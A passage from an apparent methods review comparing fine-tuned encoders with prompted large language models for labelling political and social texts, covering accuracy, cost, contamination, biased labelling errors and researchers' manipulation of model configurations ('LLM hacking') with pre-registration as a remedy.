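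RoBERTa was less accurate than GPT-3.5 at detecting misinformation, correctly classifying 61.5% of political statements as true or false, compared with 68.5% for GPT-3.5. A classifier can learn the boundaries of a category from labelled examples, but not most of the facts it would need to check a new claim.

Bucher and Martini tested newer prompted models on four political science tasks, each with 1,000 to 8,000 labelled texts. They held back 200 texts per task to test the encoders, and gave GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus instructions without examples. The table shows accuracy, with always choosing the most common label as a baseline.

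| Task | Best encoder | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Commonest label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tone of news about the US economy | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.73 |
| Stance of tweets on Brett Kavanaugh's Supreme Court nomination | 0.94 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Anger in German political texts | 0.89 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.71 |
| Nationalist parties' opposition to the EU | 0.92 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.83 |

Three of these four gaps are weak evidence of what the prompted models could do. The prompt for the Kavanaugh tweets did not mention Kavanaugh and asked for the stance "towards the given text". On the EU task, the human coders had distinguished acceptance of the status quo, demands for reform, and rejection of EU institutions or demands to leave, but the prompt asked how strongly each text favoured leaving. Since 83% of the texts fell in the middle category, a model that followed the prompt would have got many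 of them wrong.

The anger scores are stranger. Claude's accuracy was 15%, and because there were only two possible labels, reversing every answer would have raised it to 85%, close to the encoders' 89%. This suggests that the two labels were swapped somewhere in the scoring, since a model that cannot recognise anger should not be wrong so consistently.

That leaves the economic news, where the encoder led by five points. Human coders given only the failed prompts would have done badly too. Training still has an advantage here, because the encoders learned the right concept from the labels even where the prompt described a different one.

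### How many labelled texts it takes

Bucher and Martini also trained RoBERTa-large on samples of 50 to 1,000 texts. Its scores rose quickly, then began to level off between 200 and 500 texts. Once it had more than 200 texts, it outperformed BART, an older model that can label texts without task-specific training, on all four tasks.

In *Selecting Between BERT and GPT for Text Classification in Political Science Research*, Wang, Qu and Ye (2024) set a harder test for small classifiers by comparing them with GPT-4o. They prompted GPT-4o with no examples, and then with one or two per label. The table gives accuracy in percent, with GPT-4o at the lower of the two randomness settings they used.

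| Task (number of labels) | RoBERTa, 200 texts | RoBERTa, 500 texts | RoBERTa, 1,000 texts | GPT-4o, no examples | GPT-4o, best with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic news, positive or negative (2) | 71.1 | 73.4 | 73.9 | 70.2 | 73.8 |
| Party manifestos (8) | 53.9 | 56.7 | 58.2 | 47.8 | 48.8 |
| New Zealand parliamentary speeches (8) | 49.0 | 57.6 | 61.7 | 40.6 | 41.0 |
| COVID-19 policies (20) | 55.3 | 65.7 | 71.3 | 65.8 | 64.6 |
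| US State of the Union speeches (22) | 47.8 | 56.3 | 57.8 | 50.9 | 59.0 |

With 200 training texts, RoBERTa beat GPT-4o's best result on the manifestos and the New Zealand speeches. It needed more than 500 to do so on the COVID-19 policies, and 1,000 just to match GPT-4o on the economic news. On the State of the Union speeches it came close to GPT-4o's best result but never matched it. The test sets contained only 300 to 382 texts, so gaps of one or two points mean little. Wang and colleagues also used about 300 more labelled texts per task to tune RoBERTa's training, so each task required more labelling than the column headings show.

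The number of labels matters because it determines how many examples each one gets. Immigration and technology each make up about 1% of the State of the Union texts, so a random sample of 200 contains roughly two examples of each. But the number of labels doesn't explain why GPT-4o did much better on 20 types of COVID-19 policy than on eight topics in New Zealand speeches. That difference is probably due to the names of the labels. "Curfew" and "Quarantine" need little explanation, but a model has to guess which speeches the researchers would file under "Fabric of Society" and which under "Political System".

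### Four standard benchmarks in 2026

*Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (Valdes Gonzalez, 2026) compares speed and cost as well as accuracy. Valdes Gonzalez trained BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT (a smaller, faster version of BERT) on four public datasets. IMDB contains film reviews and SST-2 contains short passages about films, both labelled positive or negative. AG News contains news articles on four topics, and DBPedia contains encyclopedia entries in 14 categories, such as companies, plants and albums. The scores below are F1 averaged over the labels, and the prompts for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 contained no examples.

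| | BERT | DistilBERT | RoBERTa | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 93.4 | 92.7 | 94.8 | 96.1 | 96.5 |
| SST-2 | 94.4 | 93.5 | 93.6 | 87.0 | 91.8 |
| AG News | 94.4 | 94.1 | 94.6 | 87.9 | 91.4 |
| DBPedia | 99.4 | 99.4 | 99.3 | 96.1 | 98.8 |
| Median response time (seconds) | 0.15–0.48 | 0.10–0.23 | 0.13–0.62 | 0.34–0.41 | 1.1–1.4 |
| Cost per million texts | $8–25 | $5–12 | $7–33 | $192–843 | $327–1,175 |

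The encoders did better on three of the four datasets and cost far less to run on all four. BERT took 0.48 seconds to classify a typical IMDB review on a server rented at $53 per million seconds, or about $25 per million reviews. GPT-4o used about 333 input tokens per review at $2.50 per million and one output token at $10 per million, or $843 per million reviews. These figures use January 2026 prices and exclude the cost of training the encoders and labelling their examples, so they favour the encoders unless the number of texts is large.

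Adding labelled examples to the prompt helped on some datasets and not on others. Claude's score on SST-2 rose to 94.4, level with BERT's, but the cost nearly doubled to $600 per million texts. On AG News its score fell slightly.

One example in the AG News prompt may help explain why the encoders did well on that dataset. The article reports that Apple is about to open its second shop in Japan, and its correct label is "Sci/Tech", though many people would choose "Business". An encoder trained on thousands of labelled articles about technology companies can learn to label them this way, but the basic prompt only listed the four topic names without defining them.

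There are good reasons not to generalise from these results to a typical research project:

- The encoders had between 25,000 and 560,000 training texts, far more than most researchers could label. The results of Wang and colleagues are a better guide for a project with a few hundred labels, and there the encoder's lead was less consistent.
- All four datasets are old, and their labels are mostly simple. On DBPedia every encoder scored above 99, so the remaining differences may partly reflect errors in the reference labels. The datasets are also public, and the large models may have seen the test texts and their labels during training. That would favour the prompted models, so it is no reason to doubt the encoders' lead.
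- GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are no longer among the strongest models.

### Comparisons with late-2026 models

Šuppa and Kopčan ran the broadest recent test. They took 24 papers from computational linguistics conferences and replaced each paper's method with Jev, a commercial model that reads a text and a question and returns a probability for each possible answer. They kept each paper's label definitions and scoring, and tried to match its test texts. This gave them 46 test sets. They counted Jev as a replacement on a test set if it scored at most half a point below the published method.

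Jev passed on all 8 test sets where the published method had not learned from the paper's own labels, but on only 4 of the 38 where it had. Similar models from OpenAI, Microsoft and Cloudflare showed much the same pattern. Šuppa and Kopčan deliberately included many hard tasks, so these proportions don't apply to classification in general. Still, the results show that late-2026 models of this kind, given only a prompt, often fall short of a classifier trained on the task.

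Šuppa and Kopčan attribute 18 of Jev's 34 shortfalls to conventions that the label names don't express, as in the hate speech example. Writing these conventions into the questions added only 2.5 points on average, whereas a full automated search for better questions added 14.4. Unwritten conventions therefore seem to be only part of the explanation, unless the added sentences failed to capture them well.

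They then compared ways of using 500 labelled texts, plus several hundred more for validation, on 13 tasks where Jev had scored below the published method. Fine-tuning an encoder closed a median of 59% of that gap. The automated search, combined with a simple statistical model fitted to Jev's answers, closed 72%, though the two approaches were about equally accurate on most tasks. Fine-tuning Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight language model with 27 billion weights, closed 97%.

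This supports training on the task but weakens the case for a small model. The fine-tuned Qwen model was significantly better than the best encoder on 9 of the 13 tasks and worse on none. In 2023, a fine-tuned Llama 2 was still worse than RoBERTa at finding names in Yu and colleagues' tests. Training Qwen took about an hour on a high-end graphics processor, compared with 22 minutes for the encoder, so a research group that can rent such hardware has little reason to rule out Qwen. Small training sets are also risky for encoders. On a task about the order of events in news stories, the encoder's training was unstable and it scored 31, while Jev scored 54 with no training.

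*Anxiety Detection on Social Media* (Huynh and Pham, 2026) compared prompted models with trained classifiers at sorting Reddit posts by the forum they came from (anxiety, depression, bipolar disorder or suicidal thoughts). MentalBERT, an encoder with extra training on mental health text, was trained on 29,558 labelled posts and reached an F1 of 0.83 on the anxiety posts. Claude Sonnet 5 did slightly better with no examples, at 0.85, and GPT-5.6 Luna reached 0.81. Averaged over all four conditions, Claude was level with an ordinary BERT. The labels have plain names, so a prompted model had less to gain from examples.

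### When the texts change

A classifier learns whatever distinguishes the labels in its training texts, which may not be what the researcher has in mind. Yu and colleagues found signs of this when they examined 180 Canadian Twitter users for whom either RoBERTa or GPT-3.5, but not both, had named the right party. A political scientist read each user's tweets and tried to identify their party. The expert's answers agreed more with GPT-3.5's (kappa 0.33) than with RoBERTa's (0.07), even though RoBERTa was more accurate on the full dataset.

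Yu and colleagues conclude that RoBERTa relied on patterns unrelated to the tweets' meaning. For example, one group might have preferred the hashtag #ElectionCanada and another #Election2021. Such patterns can help a project that only needs to label more tweets from the same weeks, but they may disappear by the next election.

RoBERTa also struggled when the texts were varied from the start. On news articles from 15 fact-checking websites, it scored an F1 of 22, compared with 44 for GPT-3.5. Training it on political statements from a different dataset worked slightly better than training it on the articles themselves. Yu and colleagues attribute the poor performance to the variety of sources, but there were only 900 training articles, so a shortage of examples may have contributed.

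Huynh and Pham tested this weakness. In their data, 69% of the anxiety posts contained the word "anxiety" or a close variant, so a classifier could score well by looking for it. They deleted the names of all four conditions from the test posts and ran the models again. MentalBERT's F1 on anxiety fell from 0.83 to 0.70, while GPT-5.6 Luna's fell from 0.81 to 0.72, which put the prompted model ahead. Luna scored higher even though it gave an invalid answer on 15% of posts, each of which counted as an error. They did not run Claude in this second test.

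Deleting words is artificial, but it resembles real use, because a service that looks for early signs of anxiety most needs to find people who haven't yet named their condition. Larger trained models can have the same problem. The score of a fine-tuned Qwen model with 3 billion weights fell furthest of all, from 0.81 to 0.56.

Researchers can guard against such failures by labelling a sample of the new texts, checking the classifier on it and retraining if necessary. They face similar work when they revise the codebook, because some of the old training labels will be wrong, whereas with a large language model they only need to edit the prompt. Valdes Gonzalez recommends encoders for fixed categories but accepts that large language models are the better choice when categories change quickly.

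Neither of the late-2026 studies compared the largest general models, such as Claude Opus 5, with trained classifiers. Huynh and Pham took their labels from the forums where people posted, so there was no codebook to put in a prompt, and Šuppa and Kopčan used models built specifically to choose among fixed answers. A more informative test for a social scientist with a detailed codebook and 500 labelled texts would be to give the codebook to one of the strongest models, train an encoder and a larger open-weight model on the 500 texts, and score all three on texts from a later year.

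## The case for treating model labels as error-prone measurements

A researcher who ran that test would learn which tool works best on one task but, on the third view, would learn little about the next task. Prompted models may match people on average, as Asirvatham and colleagues found, but a study depends on the labels for its own concept and texts. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed Omar and colleagues' test on 16 of 20 datasets, but no one could have predicted from its overall record which four it would fail.

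Projects define the same label differently, so a model that works well for one project may work poorly for another. Researchers at Caltech give the example of the message "you are awful at this", which might count as toxic in an online game but not in a study of hate speech, because it doesn't target a protected group.

People who hold this view also worry that errors mostly in one direction can produce a false finding even when the model labels nearly every text correctly.

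### Twenty-seven tasks with unpublished labels

Pangakis and Wolken (2024), in *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, used GPT-4 to redo 27 labelling tasks from 11 recent social science articles. In one task, coders had marked whether a tweet criticised an academic paper, and in another, whether a Syrian death record described a targeted killing. Pangakis and Wolken took their prompts from the original coders' instructions where they could. They had GPT-4 label 250 texts per task, revised the prompt after studying the model's errors, and tested the revised prompt on 1,000 other texts.

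| Measure | Lowest of 27 tasks | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.67 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Precision | 0.03 | 0.65 | 0.96 |
| Recall | 0.25 | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| F1 | 0.06 | 0.71 | 0.97 |

On nine tasks, precision or recall was below 0.5, so GPT-4 missed more than half of the positive cases or produced more false positives than true ones. Scores varied widely even within one dataset, with F1 scores of 0.26 and 0.81 on two tasks that used the same collection of political speeches. Revising the prompts usually helped only a little.

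Pangakis and Wolken used only datasets that were password-protected or that they obtained directly from the original researchers. They did this to avoid contamination, which occurs when a model's training data include the test it is later given. Developers train large models on vast amounts of web text, so a model may have memorised the answers to a public test set. Its score then measures how well it recalls those answers and is a poor guide to how well it would label a researcher's new texts. GPT-4's training data may well include some of the tweets and speeches, but they are very unlikely to include the coders' labels.

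This design guards against contamination but doesn't measure it, because the study did not include the same tasks on public data. The low scores may therefore reflect harder tasks. Some of GPT-4's apparent errors may also be mistakes by the human coders. But BERT, trained on 1,000 of the human labels, beat GPT-4 on 10 of the 14 tasks that had enough data. On those 10 tasks, at least, the labels contained a pattern that BERT learned and GPT-4 missed.

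### How a few errors change a finding

Suppose a team compares how hostile the supporters of two parties are online, using 1,000 posts from each side. Careful readers would find 300 hostile posts from the first party's supporters and 260 from the second's, a difference that is just statistically significant (p = 0.046). A model misses 75 of the 300, perhaps because those supporters use more sarcasm, but only 5 of the 260. It never marks a harmless post as hostile, so it labels 96% of the posts correctly. But its labels put the hostile share at 22.5% for the first party and 25.5% for the second, so the second party's supporters look more hostile. If the team labelled twice as many posts and the error rates stayed the same, this false result would become statistically significant.

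Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, simulated a similar problem with 10,000 patient records, testing whether a new antibiotic caused more side effects than an older drug. The true logistic regression coefficient was 1.0. A labeller that made random errors on 15% of records produced an estimate of 0.62. One that was 94% accurate but mostly missed side effects among patients on the new drug produced 0.37. Another with the same accuracy that mostly missed side effects among patients on the older drug produced 1.43.

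They then replaced the human labels in two published studies with labels from eight open-weight models. One study had found that Russian state television was more likely to mention Russian officials in connection with good economic news than with bad. Some models reproduced this result, but Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-2.5-72B reversed it. The original labels came from crowd workers and may also contain errors, but the models' results conflict, so at least some of them must be wrong.

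The second study was a trial of a literacy programme in American primary schools. Scores from all eight models showed that it improved pupils' writing, but the estimated effects ranged from 0.19 to 0.35, compared with 0.44 from the human graders' scores. The model whose scores correlated best with the graders' scores did not produce the estimate closest to 0.44.

### What Baumann and colleagues measured

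In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) ran a far larger experiment to find out how often such errors lead to wrong conclusions. They call it "LLM hacking" when the choice of model, prompt or settings leads to an incorrect conclusion, whether by accident or on purpose. The name comes from p-hacking, in which a researcher tries different analyses until one gives a significant result, but LLM hacking changes the data rather than the analysis.

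Let θ* be the correct conclusion, Φ the set of reasonable configurations (combinations of model, prompt and settings), and θ̂(φ) the conclusion from one configuration φ. The risk of LLM hacking is then

risk = the probability that θ̂(φ) ≠ θ* when φ is drawn at random from Φ

This describes an honest researcher who picks one reasonable configuration. For a dishonest researcher, the relevant quantity is feasibility, which is 1 if at least one configuration in Φ gives the wrong conclusion they want and 0 otherwise.

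Baumann and colleagues collected 37 labelling tasks from 21 datasets and wrote or borrowed five to seven prompts for each. Eighteen models, from Llama-3.2-1B to GPT-4o, produced 13 million labels. The researchers used these to test 2,361 hypotheses, each about whether a label is more common in one group of texts than in another. One hypothesis, for example, was that Conservative manifestos in the UK contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour manifestos. They tested every hypothesis once with the human labels and once with each set of model labels, using the regression

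logit P(y = 1) = α + βx

where y is the label and x is the group. They took the result from the human labels as correct and distinguished four errors:

- **False positive (Type I):** the model's labels show a significant difference and the human labels do not.
- **False negative (Type II):** the human labels show a significant difference and the model's labels do not.
- **Wrong sign (Type S):** both show a significant difference, but in opposite directions.
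- **Wrong size (Type M):** both show a significant difference in the same direction, but of different sizes.

The table shows percentages. False positives can occur only for hypotheses where the human labels show no difference, and the other errors only for hypotheses where they show one. The overall risk is the sum of the first three error rates divided by two, which gives the two kinds of hypothesis equal weight. For GPT-4o, this is (26.3 + 31.7 + 4.3) / 2, or about 31%.

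| Source of labels | Overall risk | False positive | False negative | Wrong sign | Average error in size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 50.3 | 25.8 | 59.1 | 15.7 | 77.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.6 | 29.3 | 37.0 | 6.9 | 48.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 31.6 | 25.7 | 32.4 | 5.0 | 41.5 |
| GPT-4o | 31.2 | 26.3 | 31.7 | 4.3 | 40.5 |
| Random labels | 52.6 | 8.0 | 93.0 | 4.3 | – |

The smallest models did only slightly better than random labels. Larger models did better, but most of the improvement came below 8 billion parameters. Risk also depended heavily on the task. It was about 5% or less for several of the larger models at detecting humour, and over 65% for some models at classifying ideology or the framing of an issue.

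Deliberate manipulation was easy. For 94.4% of hypotheses where the human labels showed no difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant one. Where there was a real difference, at least one combination hid it in 98.1% of cases, and at least one reversed it in 68.3%. Even with only the seven strongest models, false positives were possible for 69.7% of hypotheses.

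The 94.4% is less surprising than it seems, because most hypotheses had about 90 combinations to choose from and each combination had a false-positive rate of at least 25%. It still matters, because readers of a published article usually see only the combination the researcher chose to report.

### Why accuracy and careful prompts protect so little

Baumann and colleagues also examined what predicts a wrong conclusion. The factors they examined explained only 15% of the variation, so wrong conclusions were largely unpredictable. Of that 15%, 57% came from whether there was a significant difference to find, 21% from the task, 10% from how far the result was from the significance threshold, and 8% from the model's F1 score. Whether the prompt was detailed and whether it included examples together accounted for about 0.1%.

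In the example of the two parties, the counts of 300 and 260 hostile posts give a p-value of 0.046. If a model misses just one of the 300, p rises to 0.052, which is above the threshold for significance. If the second party's supporters had written only 200 hostile posts, the model would have to miss 64 of the first party's before the finding disappeared. Accuracy doesn't reflect this difference, because it ignores which group the errors fall in and how far apart the groups are. On one task about school essays, some labels had an F1 of 0.93 and still led to the wrong conclusion half the time.

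However, distance from the significance threshold was only a slightly better predictor than F1, and a p-value far from the threshold did not guarantee a correct result. Errors biased in one direction can produce a large false difference as easily as a small one.

The finding about prompts is consistent with results being easy to manipulate, because the regression measured whether detailed prompts, or prompts with examples, lead to fewer wrong conclusions on average. One wording might move a p-value from 0.06 to 0.04 in one study and from 0.04 to 0.06 in the next. These effects cancel out in an average, but a researcher who sees the results before choosing a prompt can pick the wording that gives the result they want. In the experiment, the best and worst prompts for the same task differed by more than ten points of F1 on average.

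*Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) reports that Mistral, when labelling stances on abortion, classified 37.1% of texts as against it with a prompt that stressed safety and 53.9% with one that asked for reasoning first. Either prompt would have looked reasonable in a methods section, but both gave shares below the 67.5% in the reference labels.

### A hundred human labels

The simplest alternative is to discard the model's labels and analyse a small human-labelled sample. Baumann and colleagues found a false-positive rate of about 10% with 100 human labels alone. Adding those labels to a full set of model labels without any correction gave them far more data but raised the rate to between 30% and 38%, because the model's bias remained.

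The drawback of small samples is that they often miss real effects. With 50 posts from each party, a study would detect the four-point difference in hostility only about 7% of the time, and with 500 from each, about 29%. Statistical methods that use human labels to correct the model's errors also reduced false positives, but they raised the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points compared with uncorrected labels. With 1,000 human labels and no model, the overall risk was about 20%, lower on average than with any method that used model labels.

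This comparison favours the human labels because Baumann and colleagues drew the 100 or 1,000 labels from the same set that they treated as correct. The sample could be too small, but it could not contain labelling errors. A real team would hire new coders, who would make mistakes. Those mistakes might also be biased in one direction, for example if the coders all misread the same party's sarcasm.

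### Are the human labels right?

The 31% figure rests on the same assumption. Nakamura and colleagues, who see no general reason to prefer a human label, would count some of these "errors" as reasonable readings of ambiguous texts. Baumann and colleagues reduced this problem by removing texts on which the annotators disagreed, but 14 of their 37 tasks had only one label per text, so they could not detect disagreement there. In one of those 14, inferring political ideology from tweets, the labels are a matter of fact, and GPT-4o's risk was still 30%.

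A second problem is the sharp cutoff at p = 0.05. If the human labels give p = 0.04 and the model's give p = 0.06, the experiment records a wrong conclusion even though the two estimates may be almost the same. Baumann and colleagues therefore tested whether the estimates differed by more than chance. Depending on the model, the estimates did so in 58% to 66% of the cases where the conclusions disagreed. In the other 34% to 42%, it may be too strong to call the model's conclusion wrong.

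Their results on manipulation are more robust. For nearly every hypothesis, some configurations led to one conclusion and others to a different one. At least one of those conclusions must be wrong, regardless of the quality of the human labels.

One of their negative results is weak. They found no relationship between how well human annotators agree on a task and how risky model labels are, and they warn researchers not to treat high agreement as a sign of safety. But they had removed the disputed texts, so agreement was perfect on all but five of the tasks where they could measure it, which left little variation to study. Using the agreement reported in the original studies, Pangakis and Wolken found that GPT-4 did poorly where human agreement was low, but that above that level, more agreement hardly improved its scores.

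### Newer models and pre-registration

The strongest model in the experiment was a version of GPT-4o from August 2024, and the prompts did not let the models reason before answering. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, tested 20 models released between August 2025 and May 2026. They also avoided the dispute over human labels by choosing two tasks with known answers. In the first, models judged whether each of 100 peer reviews from 2020 was written by AI. The reviews predate public chatbots, so the correct share of AI-written reviews is zero. In the second, models compared food diaries from two consecutive days and picked the day with fewer calories, which should be the second day about half the time.

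Thomas and colleagues tried 11 configurations, some of which included hints about the desired answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled none of the reviews as AI-written when given them one at a time, but 13% when given ten at once. None of the five newest models labelled more than 2% as AI-written in any configuration.

On the diaries, they counted a configuration as hacked if the second day won at least 53% of the time. By their standards for the two tasks, four of the six newest models could still be hacked. But with 100 pairs of diaries, a result must reach 59% to be statistically significant, and only two configurations did, both with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Current models therefore look harder to manipulate, at least on simple questions and with 11 attempts. Neither task compares groups of texts as Baumann and colleagues did, so the results don't show how far the 31% has fallen.

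Researchers still have to choose a model, its settings and a prompt, and decide whether to validate the labels. Of the 93 papers on LLM annotation that Baumann and colleagues reviewed, 85 recommended using these models in at least some circumstances, and 48 of those 85 did not address validation. *Validating LLMs in social science* (2026) found inconsistent reporting of models and settings, and notes that testing several prompts identifies only the best of those the researcher thought of. *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) proposes measuring "inter-prompt reliability", the agreement between labels from prompts that differ in wording but not in meaning. This would reveal labels that change with the wording, but not a bias that all the prompts share.

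Baumann and colleagues recommend pre-registration, in which researchers publish their choice of models, prompts and tests before they run the analysis, and then report every combination they tried. This works in an ordinary experiment because the data do not exist yet. But with a language model, a researcher can secretly run the analysis first and then register the configuration that gave the desired result.

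Thomas and colleagues therefore suggest registering a procedure before the model that will run it is released. The researcher settles the procedure using current models, registers it with a rule for which future models qualify, and runs it on the first qualifying model to come out. In their tests, this would have stopped 17 of 23 hacks on the peer reviews and 32 of 44 on the diaries. They also tried it themselves, registering their plan on March 25, 2026, six days before Grok 4.20 came out. Of seven configurations that had hacked the previous model, only one also hacked Grok 4.20. In simulations with a real effect in the diaries, switching to the next model did not make the effect noticeably harder to detect.

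Thomas and colleagues argue that simply waiting for a better model would not be enough, because a researcher could search for a favourable configuration on that one too. Their method adds little delay, since the median wait for a new model was about ten days. Researchers who use it cannot check the final model against human labels before committing to it, but they can register a minimum score that the model must reach.

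Pre-registration only stops researchers from choosing their result. A model that misses sarcasm in one party's posts will still miss it with a pre-registered prompt, and the team will find this out only if people label some posts from both parties.

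## Accuracy on simple and complex tasks

Researchers who compare prompted models with human coders get widely varying results. *The use and methodological reporting of large language models in qualitative research*, a scoping review, reports agreement rates from 36% to 99% and attributes the spread partly to differences in task complexity. But a task can be complex in at least five ways:

- It may have many classes. "Immigration" is one of 22 topics that political scientists use to label parliamentary speeches.
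- The texts may be long. A coder might have to read a 900-word news article before choosing "municipal government criticised".
- The label may depend on knowledge of the world. If an article gives only a critic's name, a coder has to know the local politics to choose "opposition councillor".
- The researchers may have defined the category themselves. In one study of climate speeches, a sentence is "proximate" if it makes the effects of climate change seem close.
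- The label may be a subjective judgement, such as "annoyance" for the emotion in a Reddit comment.

On the evidence so far, a prompted model tends to match or beat a fine-tuned encoder when the labels have their everyday meaning, and when labelling requires knowledge that isn't in the text. An encoder with plenty of training examples tends to be more accurate when the researchers have defined the categories in their own way, or when the labels reflect the habits of particular annotators. The number of classes and the length of the texts seem to matter less, but few studies have tested their effects separately.

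### ChatGPT and difficult tasks in 2023

The idea that prompted models fail on hard tasks owes a lot to Kocoń, Cichecki and colleagues (2023, *ChatGPT*). They tested ChatGPT on 25 tasks, from spam detection to arithmetic word problems, and compared it with the best trained model they could find or rebuild for each one. ChatGPT scored lower on all 25, averaging 56.5 out of 100 against 73.7 for the trained models.

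For each task, they calculated ChatGPT's relative shortfall, or loss, and the difficulty of the task:

loss = 100% × (best − ChatGPT) / best

difficulty = 100% − best

Here "best" is the score of the best trained model. Loss correlated with difficulty at 0.46, so ChatGPT tended to fall further behind on harder tasks. It did worst on the eight tasks about emotions, where the average loss was 53%, compared with 13% on the other 17.

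The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because the best trained model's score is used to calculate both difficulty and loss. A low score makes a task count as difficult and also inflates the loss, which is a share of that score. If ChatGPT is ten points behind on two tasks where the best scores are 90 and 50, its losses are 11% and 20%. Measuring the gap in percentage points instead lowers the correlation across the 25 tasks to about 0.21.

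The emotion tasks account for the rest of the pattern. Without them, the correlation between loss and difficulty is slightly negative, at about −0.15. Spam detection was the easiest task by this definition, since the best trained model scored 99.4, but ChatGPT scored only 82.7. On sarcasm detection, one of the hardest tasks, ChatGPT came within four points of the best model.

This definition of difficulty also combines different kinds of complexity. A trained model may score badly because there were many labels, few training examples, or inconsistent annotators. The study therefore supports the narrower conclusion that ChatGPT was poor at reproducing people's labels for emotions.

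### Why emotions were so hard

Five of the eight emotion tasks used GoEmotions, a dataset in which annotators chose among 28 labels for Reddit comments. In four of these five, the model had to predict which emotions a given annotator had chosen. A trained model without information about the annotator scored 54.5, and one that took the annotator into account scored 66.1. ChatGPT scored 23.7 without information about the annotator, and between 19.0 and 23.4 when the prompt included one to three of that person's earlier labels.

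Much of what a trained model learns about emotion labels is how particular people use them. A written definition of "annoyance" doesn't contain that information, and three examples are too few to convey it.

ChatGPT was much closer on some other subjective tasks, trailing by five points on aggressive comments and six on unhealthy conversation. The long list of emotions may explain part of the difference, but it can't explain all of it, because ChatGPT was also 32 points behind on Polish consumer reviews, which had only four sentiment labels. Rewording the prompt recovered up to 14.8 of those 32 points.

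Newer models have not obviously solved the problem. Kocoń and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on five of the tasks. It did better than ChatGPT on the three language-understanding tasks but worse on both emotion tasks.

*Do LLMs Outperform Fine-tuned Transformers in Emotion Classification?* (Meinert and Koufakou, 2026) compared a Llama model with published RoBERTa results on emotion datasets. Without examples, Llama was consistently worse. Adding labelled examples to the prompt made it competitive on some datasets but not others. This would be expected if Llama lacked information about how the annotators used the labels, although a stronger model might need fewer examples.

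### Many labels, or labels with special meanings

Long lists of labels usually come with long rulebooks, so it is hard to tell which of the two lowers accuracy. Kuzman Pungeršek, Rupnik and colleagues (2025), in *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages*, compared tasks with short and long lists of labels. Their 14 test sets covered English and five South Slavic languages, with 3 labels for sentiment in parliament, 8 for the genre of web pages, 17 for news topics and 22 for topics in parliamentary speeches.

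Nine prompted models received definitions of the labels but no examples. By contrast, the sentiment encoder was trained on 13,000 labelled sentences, and the encoder for parliamentary topics on about 30,000 speeches. The table shows average ranks among the ten models compared, where 1 is best.

| Model | 11 South Slavic sets | 3 English sets | All 14 test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.6 | 1.3 | 2.3 |
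| GPT-4o | 2.5 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Fine-tuned encoder | 2.8 | 4.7 | 3.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.6 | 3.3 | 3.5 |
| Gemma 3 | 5.7 | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 8.7 | 9.0 | 8.8 |

On sentiment, most prompted models matched or beat the encoder, and only GPT-3.5-Turbo and a small DeepSeek model were consistently worse. On genre and topic, the encoders beat most prompted models. Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues suggest that sentiment is a broad notion that strong models can already identify, whereas genre and topic labels follow specific guidelines that an encoder can learn from labelled examples.

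This explanation fits genre better than topic. A large language model had assigned the topic encoders' training labels, so the encoders did not learn the guidelines from people. They may have done well because that model was stronger than most of the models compared.

In genre classification, the encoder's lead was clearest on the South Slavic web pages, but each of those three test sets had only 80 texts, and the researchers had removed the harder cases. The sentiment test sets were the only ones already public, so contamination may have helped the prompted models on that task.

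The language of the texts made a fairly small difference. The prompted models' F1 scores were lower in the South Slavic languages than in English by 2 to 7 points on parliamentary sentiment and 3 to 10 points on parliamentary topics.

Long lists of labels sometimes cause models to return a label that isn't on the list. The small DeepSeek model did this for 8% of the news articles, though several other models did it for less than 1%. Otherwise, the number of labels seems to matter less than what they are called. In Wang and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o was more accurate with 20 plainly named COVID-19 policies than with eight vaguely named topics in New Zealand speeches.

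When a label's name is vague or misleading, a model may rely on the name and neglect the definition. Halterman and Keith's models did this, but they had only 7 to 12 billion weights. *Magic Words or Methodical Work?* (McLaren, Cross and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which larger models were better at learning labels that contradict ordinary usage, so the problem is probably milder in today's strongest models. In late 2026, however, Šuppa and Kopčan still traced about half of one commercial model's shortfalls to conventions that the label names did not express.

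Frames in policy debates are another example of custom categories. *A systematic workflow for utilizing and evaluating large language models* describes a test in which a model found quotations in articles about health policy and assigned each to a frame. The model missed nuances that depended on context and did not code as well as a human. The researchers recommend using it as a second coder, whose disagreements can show the first coder which labels to recheck.

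### Outside knowledge and long texts

Prompted models have their clearest advantage when classifying a text requires knowledge that the text doesn't contain. They are trained on far more text than any encoder, which helps explain why GPT-4 beat trained classifiers at identifying politicians' parties from their messages. Törnberg notes that this was especially so when a message contained unspoken references.

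Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do BERT-Like Bidirectional Models Still Perform Better on Text Classification*, found a similar division across six datasets. They compared fine-tuned encoders with prompted models and with a method that uses a large model's internal activations. Encoders often performed best overall. They did best on tasks where patterns in the text indicate the label, while large language models did best on tasks that need deep understanding of meaning or world knowledge.

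Zhang and colleagues turned this into a procedure for choosing a method. A researcher can usually tell in advance whether a task needs outside knowledge. It is harder to know whether the texts contain a useful pattern, since the pattern may not be visible until an encoder finds it.

The Spanish news study by Bermejo and colleagues used long texts and tasks that required outside knowledge. For each article, models and student coders had to list the municipalities it mentioned, count them, and decide whether it criticised the municipal government. If it did, they also had to identify the critic and the target. An article might name a critic without saying that they were in the opposition, so the coder would need to know which party governed the town.

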